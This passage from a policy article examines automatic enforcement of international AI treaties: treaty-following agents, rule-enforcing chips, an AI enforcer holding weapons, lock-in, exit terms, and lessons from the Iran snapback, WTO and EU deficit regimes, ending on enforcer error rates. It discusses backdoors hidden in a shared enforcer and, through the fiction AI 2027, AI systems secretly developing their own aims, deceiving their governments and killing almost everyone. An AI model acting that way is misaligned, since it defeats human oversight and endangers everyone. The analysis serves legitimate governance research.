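None of this would bind a nuclear-armed state that resists, because the state owns the agents and could retrain them or replace them with ordinary software or people. The protection lasts only while rivals can check that every agent a government uses still follows the treaty, and the article treats that verification as an unsolved problem. The article also leaves the terms of withdrawal open, noting only that each agent needs current information about which provisions bind its state.

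### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Hardware could limit a government even if its officials were willing to cheat and its software would let them. In a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a small trusted processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing, monitors what the chip does and blocks work that breaks a set of rules. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could update the rules later through an agreed procedure.

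A simpler version relies on licences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a scheme from earlier research in which the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any party can halt it by withholding its key. A chip might stop working unless every party regularly renewed the chip's licence.

The 10,000 chips in the opening example need about 28 hours for a forbidden run, so a weekly licence would leave time for six such runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one in less than three hours. To stop it by withholding a key, a rival would need to approve the cluster's work every hour or two. The rival could then shut down hospitals, banks and military systems that used the same chips during any dispute between the two countries. Few governments would accept this, and great powers would probably be the least willing.

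Chips that enforce a fixed rule on their own avoid much of this, because nobody has to approve each hour's work. The rival's power then comes from the update procedure. If both states must approve a change, neither can loosen the limit alone. Both states would also have to trust the casing, and Cankaya's doubts about trusting any complex processor fully apply here.

A resisting state could still replace the chips. How long that would take depends on whether it has its own chip factories or a hidden stock. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and developers plan to build the largest kind in 12 months. Chip enforcement would therefore give other governments some warning and time, but it could not hold back a determined nuclear power indefinitely.

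### An AI that controls weapons

The boldest proposal is to give an AI system control of enough military force to enforce a settlement. Its supporters note that people can rely on contracts because a state is ready to punish whoever breaks them. Some governments have created such an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. Rival great powers have never found an institution they would all trust with the necessary force. Supporters argue that an AI could come with strong guarantees that it would keep following agreed rules even after its founders had died.

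Leaders wouldn't have to trust the system completely, because they would be comparing the arrangement with a war or with falling hopelessly behind. By then they might also depend on AI to run much of their armed forces, which would make handing over enforcement a smaller step than it looks today. However, a leader who trusts a system that her own officials built and supervise has little reason to trust one that a rival helped to build. Either side could also have hidden a backdoor in the shared system during training.

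This is the only design that could physically overpower a nuclear-armed state, but it could do so only after the state had given up the means to resist. As long as the state kept its own arsenal, an attack by the enforcer would risk the nuclear war that the settlement was supposed to prevent. The parties would therefore have to hand over their weapons in stages, and each would worry that the other was holding some back. Washington and Moscow could not agree on the order of disarmament in 1946, when the recipient was to be a commission run by people. If the handover succeeded, whoever could switch the enforcer off would hold its power over everyone else, but if nobody could switch it off, states would have no way to leave the arrangement.

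### What the draft AI treaty leaves to Washington and Beijing

The treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses none of these devices to punish a state. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, so they have as strong a motive as anyone to want a penalty that nobody can stop, but they leave the important decisions to governments, especially two of them.

The United States and China would each keep their own means of verification, which the draft supports instead of replacing with a common inspector. Other powerful states might later join them on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues require only a few parties to consent to a change, so that the rules can adapt quickly as AI improves. At first, inspectors with continuous physical access would monitor the chips. The coalition would work on tamper-resistant devices inside the chips, mainly to allow more safe uses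 with fewer inspections.

If a country refuses to stop, the draft provides for export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the country's AI project. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by Washington and Beijing to be strong enough to bring in or suppress everyone else. They may be right, but their claim is about enforcement against weaker states. If one of the two leaders cheated, the other would have to respond alone, and the great-power exemption would remain fully intact. Scher and colleagues say the structure reflects geopolitical realities.

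| Design | What it acts on | Could it bind a nuclear-armed state that resists? | Who could switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart treaty | Money deposited beforehand | Only if the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating | The network's operators, or anyone who controls the arbitrator's account |
| Treaty-following agents | The state's own AI | No | The state itself |
| Chips that refuse | Computing power | Until it obtains other chips | Whoever controls the keys or the updates |
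| AI with weapons | Armed force | Only after it has disarmed | The holders of the switch, or nobody |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Trade, travel and, at the extreme, AI projects | Only through another great power's pressure | Washington and Beijing |

### Could an enforcer become permanent?

Some researchers think that AI could make institutions last far longer than a treaty that nobody can leave for ten years. The fullest version of this argument is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They claim that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

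Human institutions drift from their goals because their members die, forget, disagree and rebel. An institution run by AI could store its goals as digital data and keep copies in many places. It could often reset its systems to a tested state, or consult an unaltered copy of the original system before an important decision. It could also consult several copies and follow the majority. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. A coup from within would be much harder because the institution would not need the loyalty of soldiers or officials.

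The argument depends on three large assumptions: that artificial general intelligence exists, that someone has worked out how to give AI systems the intended goals, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and armed it to defend itself. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident that the goals could be stored and a dominant institution defended, and less confident that the AI's motives would stay fixed. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, but they distinguish this from the claim that such a society is likely.

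The third assumption limits what the argument can show about rivals, because an institution that already dominates the world faces no resisting nuclear power. *AGI and Lock-in* briefly suggests that rivals might create such an institution by jointly designing AI systems that represent a compromise between their interests, then giving those systems the military means to enforce it. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this speculative, and consider agreement between rivals a much larger obstacle than the economic cost.

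The more immediate concern for treaty drafters is that a temporary institution could become permanent. Central enforcement of international agreements is one of the investments that could make that change easy. Governments might build an enforcer to police one narrow ban and later extend its life and remit with little difficulty. If the AI systems answered to particular leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could use the same machinery to keep themselves in power.

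The calculation about five copies also has a weak point, because it assumes that the copies make unrelated errors. That is reasonable for a damaged memory chip but not for a flaw in their shared training. Error correction preserves whatever the designers put in, so if they chose the wrong threshold or misunderstood what the AI had learned, every copy would repeat the mistake.

### A fictional enforcer

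*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains the best-known story about a jointly built enforcer. It is fiction, but its writers meant it as a serious attempt to imagine the next few years. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each come to depend on a superhuman AI. The two AIs help negotiate a peace treaty and design a common successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as the treaty's guarantor. Consensus-1 runs on new hardware built to reveal tampering.

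The leaders believe that the enforcer, Consensus-1, will protect both countries, but the American and Chinese systems have secretly developed aims of their own, and Consensus-1 embodies a compromise between them. The governments have handed their power to something neither controls, and it eventually kills almost everyone.

The story includes several safeguards that writers on real treaties recommend, such as joint development and tamper-resistant hardware. These protect each government from the other, but not from a problem that affects both at once, because the officials who were supposed to check the design relied on the same AI systems that had produced it. A fictional story isn't evidence that this is likely, and tests are needed to find out whether real AI agents stay within their orders. But it shows why joint development addresses Vaynman's concern about spying better than the fear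 of an enforcer that escapes control.

### The case for binding early

Some people worried about AI draw the opposite lesson and want binding agreements soon. While neither rival knows who will win, both can gain from an agreement that insures them against losing. That shared interest fades as one nears a decisive lead, and the other may then consider a desperate attack. Small agreements could also grow into larger ones as confidence builds.

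This argument is persuasive about timing, but the drafters of early agreements also know the least. The right threshold for training runs could change within a year, and nobody yet knows what evidence should count as proof that more powerful AI is safe. So an early deal especially needs terms that let the parties correct it.

### Expiry dates and notice

Finke looked at the exit terms of eight international arrangements on arms and the environment. None sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. The terms mainly cover states that want to leave before then. He distinguishes withdrawal from a "relaxation condition", a test that raises the limit on training once it is met. In his view, a good condition would track the actual risk, preserve enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have some precedent, roughly in that order of importance.

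His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or let it end. Any state could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

An expiry date gives states back a way out, but the penalties deter less as the date approaches. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race while obeying every rule. Keeping each state's deposit in escrow for, say, a year after expiry would partly solve this, because a state that cheated on the last day could still lose its deposit. Developers could still prepare to race without breaking any rule, so there would be nothing to punish.

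What happens if the parties can't agree at the deadline also matters. If the treaty then ends, as in Finke's design, any state can escape it by refusing an extension, and the state that expects to win the race has the most reason to refuse. If the treaty continues by default, the states that benefit from the limits gain the advantage.

Notice periods involve a similar trade-off, because a longer one would protect members better from each other but leave them more exposed to outsiders. Finke arrives at four months by imagining a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and has started to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead of it. But he also assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, so if the leader withdrew with four months' notice, its nearest rival would not have enough time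 to catch up. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

Automatic enforcement makes withdrawal harder in another way, because someone must decide whether a state has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the second time in 2003, and many other members do not accept that it was valid. Diplomats have been able to leave the question open for more than twenty years. An AI enforcer would have had to treat North Korea either as a former member with no obligations or as a member in flagrant breach. In the second case, it would have started punishing a country that was about to test a nuclear bomb.

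Finke assumes throughout that no party can technically halt another's AI development, so reputation is the main reason to comply. His exit terms are therefore designed for a treaty without automatic penalties. If leaving cancels a penalty immediately, a state that cheats will leave to avoid it. A treaty with penalties would need to keep them in force during the notice period and apply them to violations committed before it.

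### Who holds the switch

Governments could also keep the enforcer and share the means of stopping it. If either state can switch it off alone, it gives no protection, because a violator will use the switch. If both must agree, a violator can't stop the penalty by itself, so the threat stays credible. But a state wrongly found in violation can't stop it by itself either, and its rival may be happy with the mistake. Requiring both to agree is therefore useful mainly against a malfunction that hurts both sides.

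A third key held by a neutral country would help with some mistaken findings, provided that any two of the three keys could stop the enforcer. Great powers would then put pressure on the neutral country, and might regain their old exemption that way. Smaller states would have much less influence over its vote.

It may be better to treat penalties differently depending on whether they can be undone. Halting a suspicious training run for a week does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong. At $2 an hour for each chip, 10,000 idle chips would cost about $3.4 million, which an escrow account could repay. The halt can therefore be automatic, and switching it off can require both states to agree, because delay would favour a cheat. Forfeiting a large deposit, destroying equipment or using force would wait for a human decision, and either state could insist on a review first.

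This arrangement would keep some of the credibility that Schelling described, because the halt would come at once and without a vote. It would not cover undeclared data centres, and a government that controlled the building could still send soldiers to remove the equipment that imposed the halt. That would be an open breach, and the other members would have to decide how to respond.

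## How existing automatic penalties have worked: the record of three regimes

Governments are already subject to a mild form of automatic enforcement in UN sanctions on Iran, trade disputes, and European Union budget deficits. In all three, a penalty or ruling takes effect unless enough governments vote to stop it, so a violator's allies now have to win a vote to stop it, when previously they only had to block a vote to approve it. None of these rules uses AI, but each has conflicted with the interests of a powerful state.

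### Iran: a veto that protects the penalty

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted most UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Restoring them by an ordinary vote would have required nine of the Security Council's fifteen members and no veto, and Russia or China might well have used one. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) gets around this with a procedure known as snapback:

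1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution that would keep them lifted, so another member cannot use its veto to shield the violator.

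Only the decision is automatic. Under the deal, a complaining state is expected to first spend about 35 days on talks, in a commission of the parties and then among foreign ministers or before a three-member advisory board, whose opinion is not binding. The IAEA reports on what Iran is doing, but a single government can act on its own belief that Iran has violated the deal, without a finding by a court or inspector.

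Any of the seven states in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, including Iran, could start the process for restoring UN sanctions, but those sanctions applied only to Iran. If Iran had used the process to complain about the United States, it would have restored the sanctions on itself. When the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions in May 2018, inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran had no penalty to trigger against the United States, so its only remedy was to stop complying, which it began to do in 2019.

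Washington tried to use snapback anyway in 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution gave it a "fixed right" to do so, whatever it had done about the deal. Most Council members replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The resolution did not specify who should decide whether the United States was still a participant, so the members' refusal to act settled the dispute.

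The next attempt came from Britain, France and Germany. *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231* (2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General, cites the IAEA's finding that Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted size. Yet the three governments sent their notice only on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the mechanism was due to expire. Britain told the Council that they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran worked with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. The drafters had taken the decision away from the Council, but the three governments still chose when to act, and they used the threat to bargain.

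The reversed vote then worked as its drafters intended. On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the UN's meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a draft extending the relief failed by the same margin, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Nine votes would have been just enough to impose sanctions in the ordinary way, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. Because the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, they came back at the end of 27 September without any member having to veto the drafts.

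Russia, China and Iran called the European notice "null and void". In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated in August, Russia acknowledged that the old sanctions apply by default if the Council fails to adopt the resolution. But it objected that the Europeans had broken the deal and that the parties had never agreed to open the dispute procedure. Iran's Foreign Ministry added that the Council had already rejected the American attempt in 2020. The Europeans answered that they had opened the procedure in January 2020 and followed the rules "to the letter". No one had the authority to settle the disagreement. Since 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire, Russia, China and Iran have treated the UN's involvement with Iran's nuclear programme as over.

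The UN Secretariat notified members that the sanctions were back in force, and the UN restored the old sanctions list, according to the UN Mine Action Service. Carrying out the sanctions has gone much less smoothly. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee them, and a panel of experts is supposed to investigate breaches. By December 2025, France, Britain and the United States were likely to press for a committee chair, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Members still had not agreed on one in September 2026. China and Russia had also rejected all eight experts whom the Secretariat proposed, according to diplomats in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

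*Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) describes a last effort to revive the committee. On 17 September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council again, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members agreed, but Russia and China vetoed it. Washington said that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. The drafters had ensured that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but a veto could still block the work of enforcing them.

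Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, and the European Union has restored its own. France is studying other ways to enforce the UN sanctions. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that one possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that replaced the UN's North Korea experts after a Russian veto in 2024. The asset freezes and arms embargo hurt Iran, but two of the states best placed to undermine them deny that they exist.

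### The World Trade Organization: a court without judges

Under the trade rules in force before 1995, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. Requests for a panel or for permission to retaliate are also granted unless every member agrees to refuse them. The WTO lets the winner raise tariffs on the loser, up to a value that arbitrators can set, but imposes no penalty itself.

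This system sometimes restrained even the United States. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared to retaliate against some $2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December, more than a year early. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, Brazil won the right to retaliate in 2009. Washington kept the subsidies and from 2010 paid Brazil's cotton industry about $147 million a year so that Brazil would not retaliate. The payments were close to the escape fee that Rosendorff and Milner recommended, though nobody had planned them as one.

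The losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges on four-year terms and needed three of them for each case. Its rulings took effect by default, but appointing a judge required the consent of all member governments, so any one of them could block an appointment.

American officials complained that the judges missed their deadlines, kept hearing cases after their terms had ended, and above all invented obligations that governments had never accepted. Many of the rulings they objected to restricted American duties on cheap imports. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for one judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a case.

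A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a body that no longer functions, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". It gives the United States and other governments back the power they had before 1995 to block rulings. The director of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

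On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the vacancies be filled, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which the judges had gone beyond the agreements. Colombia's group holds that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies, but nobody can enforce that duty without the court. Reform is moving slowly, and a WTO General Council meeting that autumn produced no decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

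At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties, including one of 25 per cent on most Brazilian goods. The United States objected. WTO rules allow it to do that only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing.

### The European Union: fines that nobody pays

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. When France and Germany had both exceeded the limit for a second year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving them a step closer to fines. On 25 November 2003 the finance ministers declined and suspended the procedure. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 because the ministers had made up their own procedure, but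 accepted that they did not have to vote for the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

The debt crisis that began in Greece persuaded them to tighten the rules again. Since 2011, a fine the Commission recommends for a euro country stands unless a qualified majority of ministers (a large weighted majority) rejects it within ten days. Governments would therefore need many more allies to repeat what happened in 2003. But ministers must first find, by an ordinary qualified majority, that the country has failed to act, and the Commission can change its mind.

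Both steps mattered in 2016. In July the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The fines could have reached 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and in August the ministers agreed. The fines were cancelled without anyone needing to form a majority to block them. France had by then received several extensions of its deadline. When a journalist asked why, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker replied, "because it is France".

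The EU has collected fines under the 2011 rules for false statistics but not for overspending. Spain paid about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018, in both cases because a regional government had misreported its accounts. This is mildly encouraging for a monitoring treaty, since the misreporting was a clear fact and the fines were small.

A reform in 2024 gave governments longer to adjust and made the fines smaller, partly because fines in the billions had proved impossible to impose. Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, may be the first to pay one. In July the Council of the EU opened a procedure against it and told it to limit spending growth to 4.2 per cent this year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches deficit crackdown on Bulgaria over forecast breaches through 2027* (2026). The Commission expects growth of 10.7 per cent, which would exceed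 the limit by 2.3 per cent of GDP, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026). Finance ministers will vote in the Council on the finding of non-compliance on 11 December. The fine would be up to 0.02 per cent of GDP, according to BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* (2026). That comes to about €25 million, less than 1 per cent of the excess spending.

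Prime Minister Roumen Radev called the proposal to fine Bulgaria unfair because other countries in the same procedure are also failing to cut their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). The Commission's treatment of larger states gives his complaint some support. In June it found that France, Italy and seven others had taken effective action, according to the Bulgarian report *ЕК похвали Румъния* (2026). In November it warned Germany about its spending but decided that a procedure was not warranted, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* (2026). The Ukrainian agency UNN's *ЄС пригрозив Німеччині та Франції санкціями через надмірний дефіцит бюджету* (2026) attributes the decision not to open a procedure against Germany to an exemption.

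The Commission may, however, be applying the rules as written rather than showing favouritism. Nineteen states have used a flexibility clause that the EU has opened up for defence spending. Bulgaria used it too, but its overspending is large by any standard, and defence did not account for all of it. The case still shows how much judgement comes before the automatic step, since officials have to decide which spending counts and whether a government's efforts were good enough.

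### How the strong states got out

| Regime | Who judges | Who can stop the penalty | What powerful states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Any state in the deal, on its own belief | The Security Council, with nine votes and no veto | The United States left the deal unpunished; Russia and China deny that the sanctions exist and block their oversight |
| WTO rulings | A panel, then appeal judges | All members together; since December 2019, the loser alone | The United States blocked the appointment of judges |
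| EU deficit fines | The Commission, then a majority of ministers | A qualified majority of ministers, or the Commission itself | France and Germany had their procedures suspended; France later got extra time |

No great power had to win the reversed vote to block or weaken enforcement. The United States stopped WTO rulings by leaving the court without judges, and Russia and China weakened the sanctions on Iran by leaving them without a committee. In Europe, governments and the Commission stopped most cases before the automatic step began. Because only the decision was automatic, the political fight moved to observing, judging or acting, wherever some form of consent was still needed.

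These escapes were also politically easy. Washington did not have to defy a particular ruling to halt the system, and Russia and China only had to withhold their agreement to a list of names. A government that would hesitate to break a treaty openly may be willing to refuse an appointment. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore also need to set defaults for routine matters, such as who replaces a departing inspector, who approves a software update, and what happens when nobody agrees on the budget. The WTO's drafters, for example, could have let judges stay on until members chose successors.

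It is less clear that the strong states would have signed such a treaty. The United States was among the governments that pushed for binding trade rulings, and it has filed more complaints than any other member, 124 by the legal director's count. It wanted automatic enforcement while it expected to use it more often than be subject to it, and turned against the judges after losing cases it cared about. Snapback suited all five permanent members of the Council because none of them could be its target.

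AI monitoring would have changed almost nothing in these disputes, except perhaps in the EU's cases of false statistics. The enrichment levels, the steel tariffs and the size of the French deficit were widely known, and the arguments were about what the rules meant and who could apply them.

### Did the rules still raise compliance?

These rules may have changed the behaviour of many governments even though a few powerful ones escaped punishment. A penalty works best when it deters violations and never has to be imposed, so its successes are harder to see than its failures, and counting the famous escapes may be the wrong way to judge it.

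The WTO offers the best support for this view. Members still bring it their disputes, and many losing governments choose not to appeal, although an appeal would free them from the ruling because the appeals court no longer functions. In the year to September 2026 there were four such appeals, compared with three resolutions and three settlements. A group of members that includes the EU and China has agreed to use arbitration in place of the court. But since 2019 these governments have complied without a reliable automatic rule, which suggests they value the trading system more than they fear the penalty. Governments that choose not to appeal would also probably have complied anyway.

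The steel case shows that a penalty can change a great power's behavior, but the EU was behind that penalty. Automatic permission to punish is little use to a country that would be hurt more than its target. Ecuador, for example, won the right to retaliate against the EU over bananas in 2000 but never used it, since higher tariffs on European goods would have hurt Ecuador more.

In the EU, Portugal left the deficit procedure in 2017 and Spain in 2019, and Italy may follow in 2027. The threat of fines may have helped, but so did economic recovery, and the two are hard to separate. Hungary is a clearer case. It does not use the euro, so it risks losing EU money instead of paying fines. In March 2012 ministers suspended €495 million of its funding, and they restored it three months later, after Hungary had changed its budget. France was in the procedure from 2009 to 2018 and entered it again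 in 2024.

Iran is the least encouraging case. It kept to the nuclear limits for more than three years, while it had sanctions relief to lose. It lost much of that relief when Washington restored its own sanctions, and the threat of snapback did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Iran had also announced in 2015 that it would treat a return of the sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, so the Europeans could use the penalty only once, and doing so would probably end the agreement. Inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

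On balance, the rival reading is right about ordinary disputes. Automatic rules probably raise compliance where a breach does limited harm, the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, and the injured side can retaliate. The minor rules of an AI treaty, the ones suited to fixed penalties, might work the same way. A ban on training a decisive model looks much more like the Iranian case, in which the government thought its security was at stake and the penalty could take little more from it.

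### What is missing from these cases

In all three regimes, someone has to act between a finding and a penalty. A government had to send the notice about Iran, a winning government has to ask for permission to retaliate at the WTO, and the Commission has to recommend a fine. Every escape from a penalty depended on people like these or on those who appoint and oversee them. We therefore cannot infer from these cases what a powerful state would do about an AI enforcer that needed none of them. It might comply, or it might look for another way to escape, such as interfering with the enforcer's power supply.

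These regimes also don't show how governments would react to a mistaken penalty that took effect within hours. None of their penalties resulted from a sensor fault or a misread signal, and all of them moved slowly enough for lawyers to argue. Snapback, the fastest, took 30 days from the notice.

The record also has a selection problem, because it covers only automatic rules that governments were willing to accept, and they may have accepted them because of the openings. A regime without openings might have bound the strong states more tightly, or governments might never have agreed to it.

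Article 19 of the UN Charter, an older rule, comes closer to a penalty with no human step. A member that owes two years of contributions "shall have no vote" in the General Assembly, and the Assembly needs to vote only to excuse a state that cannot pay. Small countries lose their votes this way fairly often. In 1999 the United States was close to the limit and paid enough to keep its vote, so the rule can work on a great power when complying costs little.

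The outcome was different in 1964, when the Soviet Union had passed the limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed. Moscow had warned that it might leave the UN if it lost its vote. The other members went almost the whole session without voting on anything, to avoid the question of who could vote, and in 1965 Washington stopped insisting that the Soviet Union lose its vote. A program that controlled the voting system would have cut the Soviet Union off on the first day, with no way to assess whether the threat was serious.

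## Could an AI enforcer be trusted? Evidence from tests and incidents

A program that took away the Soviet Union's UN vote in 1964 would at least have acted on correct facts, because anyone could add up the unpaid contributions. An AI enforcer would have to act on evidence that is much harder to interpret, such as chip logs and network traffic. Before submitting to one, a government would want to know how often the AI would punish an innocent state, and whether it would stay within its mandate once it had the power to act.

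### How small error rates add up

Suppose a treaty covers 200 data centres and an AI system checks each of them daily, for a total of 73,000 checks a year. Suppose also that the system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, that a real violation happens once in ten years, and that the system catches 99 per cent of real violations. These numbers are invented.

The system would falsely flag a site about seven times a year. Over a decade it would raise 73 false alarms and, almost certainly, one real one, so only about 1.3 per cent of its alarms would be real. Catching every violation would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the alarms come from the huge number of checks where there is no violation, so only a lower false-alarm rate would help.

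| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 a year | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 a decade | 12% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 every 14 years | 58% |
| 1 in 7.3 million | 1 a century | 91% |

The seven false alarms a year in the first row could be a tolerable nuisance if AI inspectors only reported and each alarm led to a visit. If each one led to a penalty, few governments would stay in the treaty for long. Reducing wrongful penalties to one a century would require an error rate of about 1 in 7 million.

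It would be hard to prove that a system was that good. Even if it never raised a false alarm, the parties would need about 22 million checks to be 95 per cent confident that it met the required rate, and those checks would take 300 years of normal operation. Engineers could replay old records much faster, but those records would contain only the kinds of fault that had already happened.

An easier approach is to require two systems to agree before imposing a penalty. If each raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together once in 100 million. But if one in every hundred of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, the joint rate rises to 1 in a million, or a wrongful penalty every 14 years. That rate will hardly improve unless somebody finds the shared cause, which could be training data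 common to two AI models or a faulty software update that reaches all 200 sites on the same morning.

Deliberate deception makes the calculation even less reliable. A cheat picks the time and method that the system is most likely to miss, so the 99 per cent detection rate applies only to careless cheats. False alarms can be deliberate too. If a finding leads to a penalty without any human decision, anyone who can fake the evidence at a rival's data centre can make the enforcer punish that rival. A state could also set off harmless alarms at its own sites until the other members got tired of them and agreed to a looser threshold. A trial run in which everyone complied would not show how well the system handles any of these tactics.

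### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command. He judged it false and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The five reports had a single cause, as in the example of the two systems that share a fault, so they did not confirm one another even if they seemed to.

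Part of what Petrov did could be written into a program. A rule requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor before any alarm counts would have produced the same result that night. His sense of what an attack should look like is harder to program, because the designers would have had to think of it beforehand. Still, this is one case, and it is famous because the human was right. Another officer might have followed orders, and Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning anyway.

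AI treaties also have an advantage over missile defence, because a suspicious training run usually leaves more time to respond than a missile in flight. When it doesn't, a reversible automatic halt would give someone like Petrov time to examine the evidence.

### Whether models give the same answer twice

Public measures of how well AI agents handle long tasks are a poor guide to how an enforcer would perform. METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reports the length of task that a model completes half the time and the shorter length that it completes 80 per cent of the time. These lengths have grown quickly, but even a system that got 99 per cent of its 73,000 yearly checks right would make 730 mistakes a year. Errors also accumulate over long investigations. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, would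 complete a 1,000-step inquiry without an error about 37 per cent of the time.

An enforcer also has to reach the same verdict whenever it sees the same evidence. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested something close to this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 questions by changing the country involved and adding extra sentences. They put each question to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

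All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalating a crisis and 65 per cent of those about arms control. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that leaves randomness in the answers and shuffled the options each time. An enforcer could run with the randomness turned down, but its consistent answers might still be wrong. Google's Gemini gave the steadiest answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

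The answers also depended on which country a model was advising. In otherwise identical situations, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some models cited them. The difference still matters for the claim that software would apply one rule to every state, because a model trained on a lot of text about North Korea may judge North Korean chip logs differently from identical logs from another state.

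The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same fictional crisis, changing only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would have an English and a Chinese text, so its drafters would need to show that an enforcer reached the same findings from both.

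### Language models in simulated crises

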